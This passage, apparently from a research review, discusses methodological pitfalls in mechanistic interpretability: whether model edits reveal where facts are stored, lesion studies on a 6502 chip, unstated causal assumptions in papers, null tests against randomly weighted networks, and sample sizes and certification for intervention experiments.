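Later work has partly explained the mismatch. Makelov and colleagues found that an edit can apparently succeed by creating a new pathway to the answer. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch reported in 2025 that the best possible edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as training the whole model to behave as desired, so a successful edit isn't good evidence of location either. But location can still matter for some purposes. In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues chose which parts to edit by studying how models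 retrieve facts, instead of ranking parts by their effect on the output. Their edits held up better when the researchers reworded the questions or tried to retrain the model on the old facts.

### Is there a Donkey Kong transistor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the chip running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then removed each of its roughly 3,500 transistors in turn and checked which games still started.

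Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the rest stopped only one or two. The chip's transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game may need a particular job that the others don't. No transistor is responsible for Donkey Kong in particular, though a neuroscientist might conclude that one was if removing it stopped only that game.

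Each result was true as a claim about the difference that removing a transistor made, but wrong as an account of mechanism, because "Donkey Kong" doesn't describe what the transistor does. Testing more games would probably have exposed the mistake, but repeating the same removal wouldn't have.

Researchers have since built on this approach in two ways. Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag (2022) removed parts of a small neural network that played an arcade game. They found that removing one part at a time gave a biased picture, and that removing several together corrected it. Others have built systems with known mechanisms to test whether interpretability methods can recover them. In 2023, for example, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which turns human-written algorithms into the weights of a transformer.

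### Do papers state their assumptions?

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. In *Position* (May 2026), Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu argue that interpretability papers rarely state any. They examined ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. None included a test that could have shown its causal claim to be false, although three partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were.

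Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers report a validation score instead of stating an assumption. A score, such as the size of a patch's effect, shows what happened under an intervention but not why the result supports one mechanism over another. Five of the ten papers offered a score as causal support without separating these two questions. Only two separated them clearly, and both were critiques of existing methods.

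Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves and a single coder classified them, so we can't tell from the counts how common the problem is. They then had two people code 30 more papers, and again found no section on identification assumptions. But these coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, which aren't enough to tell whether a paper has such a section, so this result adds much less than it seems to. The coders also often disagreed about how fully papers disclosed assumptions, with a kappa score of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements, either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of an assumption.

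The list of assumptions is useful even if the counts are weak. For activation patching, Lin and Liu name three:

- Circuit completeness: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits.
- Metric sufficiency: the measured behaviour reflects the property the researchers care about.

For causal abstraction, they name two:

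- Alignment faithfulness: the match between network and algorithm survives interventions.
- Optimisation validity: the search finds genuine alignments rather than statistical artefacts.

Not every claim requires every listed assumption. Researchers must assume circuit completeness to say that they have found the whole mechanism, but not to say only that the S-Inhibition Heads make a difference. They have to assume alignment faithfulness only for the pairs they haven't tried, because interchange interventions test it directly for the others. The list for causal abstraction also omits a necessary assumption about which maps to allow. Unrestricted maps produce contrived matches that hold under every permitted intervention, so neither listed assumption excludes them.

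Lin and Liu borrow their proposal from economics, where researchers routinely state what must be true for their data to support a causal conclusion. They want authors to say whether a paper makes a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Economists often need strong assumptions because they can't run the experiment, whereas anyone with a network's weights can. The comparison therefore fits claims about a mechanism or an algorithm, which still rest on many assumptions, better than claims about a single patch, which rest on very few.

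Lin and Liu consider the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need a theory of causes. They reply that engineers can describe what they did without causal vocabulary, in which case the rule doesn't apply. They also accept that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests.

### Would an untrained network give the same result?

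In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon whose activity seemed to track the photographs, because the researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this with methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, and distinguishes four kinds of failure:

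- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample or training run, or on testing many things without correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the 85 circuits for XOR that Méloux and colleagues found in one small network.
- Mismatch: the researchers measured something other than what they claim, as when a probe reads a concept from a network and they report that the network uses it.

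Treating Meng and colleagues' restoring results as a guide to editing was arguably a mismatch in this sense.

The paper proposes that researchers run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If they use B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

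The paper's three worked tests all use probes. In one, probes were used to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones based on the activations of the language model BERT. They beat guessing at every layer but did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of the model. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already present in the words, and random layers preserve it.

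The same test would catch some misleading results in causal abstraction, such as the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues got from randomly initialised Pythia models. If all B random copies score 100%, no trained model can score higher, so p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1.

For a plain patch, comparing the trained network with a random one can show whether training made the effect larger. Overwriting an activation in a random network may also change the output, and a claim that it did would be true. The comparison therefore matters if someone claims that the network *learned* a mechanism, but not if they claim only that the patch changed the output.

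Researchers can also randomise less, by resetting one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, or using a copy from partway through training. Each choice tests a different alternative. None of them solves non-identifiability, since several incompatible explanations may all beat the random copies. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations. It adds that asking fewer questions can't rule any of them out, because every explanation that answered all the questions perfectly will still answer the remaining ones.

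### How many runs are enough?

A score from a sample of prompts also needs a margin of error. Asiaee provides a way to calculate one that covers both patching effects and interchange intervention accuracy. The experimenter first states which inputs and which interventions the claim is about, and scores each run from 0 to 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over that whole collection. If the experimenter fixes the number of runs n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample average is within

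√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this requires 738 runs.

Experimenters often look at results as they come in and stop when they like what they see, which makes an ordinary margin of error too narrow. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, whose margins hold simultaneously after every run, so experimenters can stop whenever they want. Asiaee certified that restoring 13 heads in GPT-2 Small recovers at least 90% of the score on the task of naming the indirect object. This took 102 runs with a version whose margins narrow faster when the scores vary little, and 1,875 with a simpler version.

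These guarantees hold only for the stated set of interventions. Asiaee removed half the units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then tested whether the smaller network still matched the original when he swapped some of the remaining activations between inputs. Agreement was 99% when he swapped each activation with a probability of 0.1 and 69% when he raised the probability to 0.5, so readers can learn very little from either figure without the probability.

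A precise figure can also fail to identify the mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, restoring just three Name Mover Heads recovered 96% of the score, almost as much as restoring all 13. These heads act late, so their clean outputs already reflect the work of earlier heads. We can be certain of both results and still not know which set of heads is the mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges this, describing the method as a solution to estimation that leaves identification unresolved.

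An average over a sample of interventions also doesn't establish the result of any particular intervention outside it. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) try to provide a guarantee for untested interventions in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Their method starts with a set of candidate causal models that all fit the observational data. It looks for an intervention on which the candidates disagree, runs it on the real system, and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. When the remaining candidates' predictions differ by no more than a small tolerance on every permitted intervention, the method certifies that they agree with the real system on all of those interventions, including the ones nobody ran.

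Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on networks that look at three coloured digits. In the ordinary images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could answer correctly by reading either shape or colour. The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify how a network would respond to limited changes. The researchers then checked the certificates against every permitted intervention and found that all were correct whenever the true description of the network was among the candidates.

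When none of the candidates was correct, the method could fail without any sign of trouble. In some networks, the computation of the answer bypassed a unit that every candidate treated as a cause, so overwriting that unit changed nothing. The candidates all made the same wrong prediction about this, and the method did not check it because it tests only predictions on which candidates disagree. In the tests that allowed overwriting this unit and the widest range of changes, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these.

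When researchers compare several algorithms with a network, the one that fits best may still be wrong, because all of them could share a mistake. Researchers should therefore include some tests that are not based on any of the candidates.

### Is there an explanation to find?

Researchers also disagree about what a correct explanation describes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi take the realist view that trained networks contain explanations for researchers to extract. They argue that a network can deal with new inputs only if it has picked up regularities in its training data. On their view, such a network has internal structure, whether or not anyone has described it, that allows a much shorter description of its behaviour than a list of inputs and outputs.

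On this view, an explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. A short program that gives all of GPT-2's answers through different steps would predict well but would not explain GPT-2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the extra requirement explanatory faithfulness and measure it by how closely the values in the explanation match the activations at each layer.

Researchers can't choose an explanation by this standard alone. A complete copy of the network would match it perfectly without explaining anything, so they have to decide which details to leave out and which alignment maps to allow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this. They accept that the best explanation depends on people's existing concepts and goals, and that researchers interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They also treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms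 networks learn.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a pragmatic view, on which explanations are models that people build to answer chosen questions, and good ones help them predict and control the network. It argues that realists, who believe that a network has one true algorithm, need the same evidence as pragmatists, because they still have to show that the data single out that algorithm.

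The earlier network computes x twice and outputs the larger copy. Swapping the copies leaves the network unchanged, so a preference for simplicity can't decide which copy is the circuit. A realist will object that choosing either one is wrong, because the network uses both. A pragmatist can reach the same conclusion by removing each copy separately, since treating either copy as the whole circuit wrongly implies that removing it will destroy the output.

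In practice, realists and pragmatists often recommend the same experiments. Both can reject the label "Donkey Kong transistor", the realist because the chip's design shows what the transistor does, and the pragmatist because the label would probably fail to predict what happens with other games. They differ more over explanations that no possible intervention could distinguish. A realist may think that one of them describes the network's real steps, while a pragmatist sees no reason except convenience to choose between them.

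A realist and a pragmatist may also value the same result differently. A realist could count a correct account of where GPT-J stores a fact as progress even if it never helped anyone edit the model better. A pragmatist would ask what the account was for. An engineer who wants to change the fact, for example, may do better to try editing each layer and see what works.
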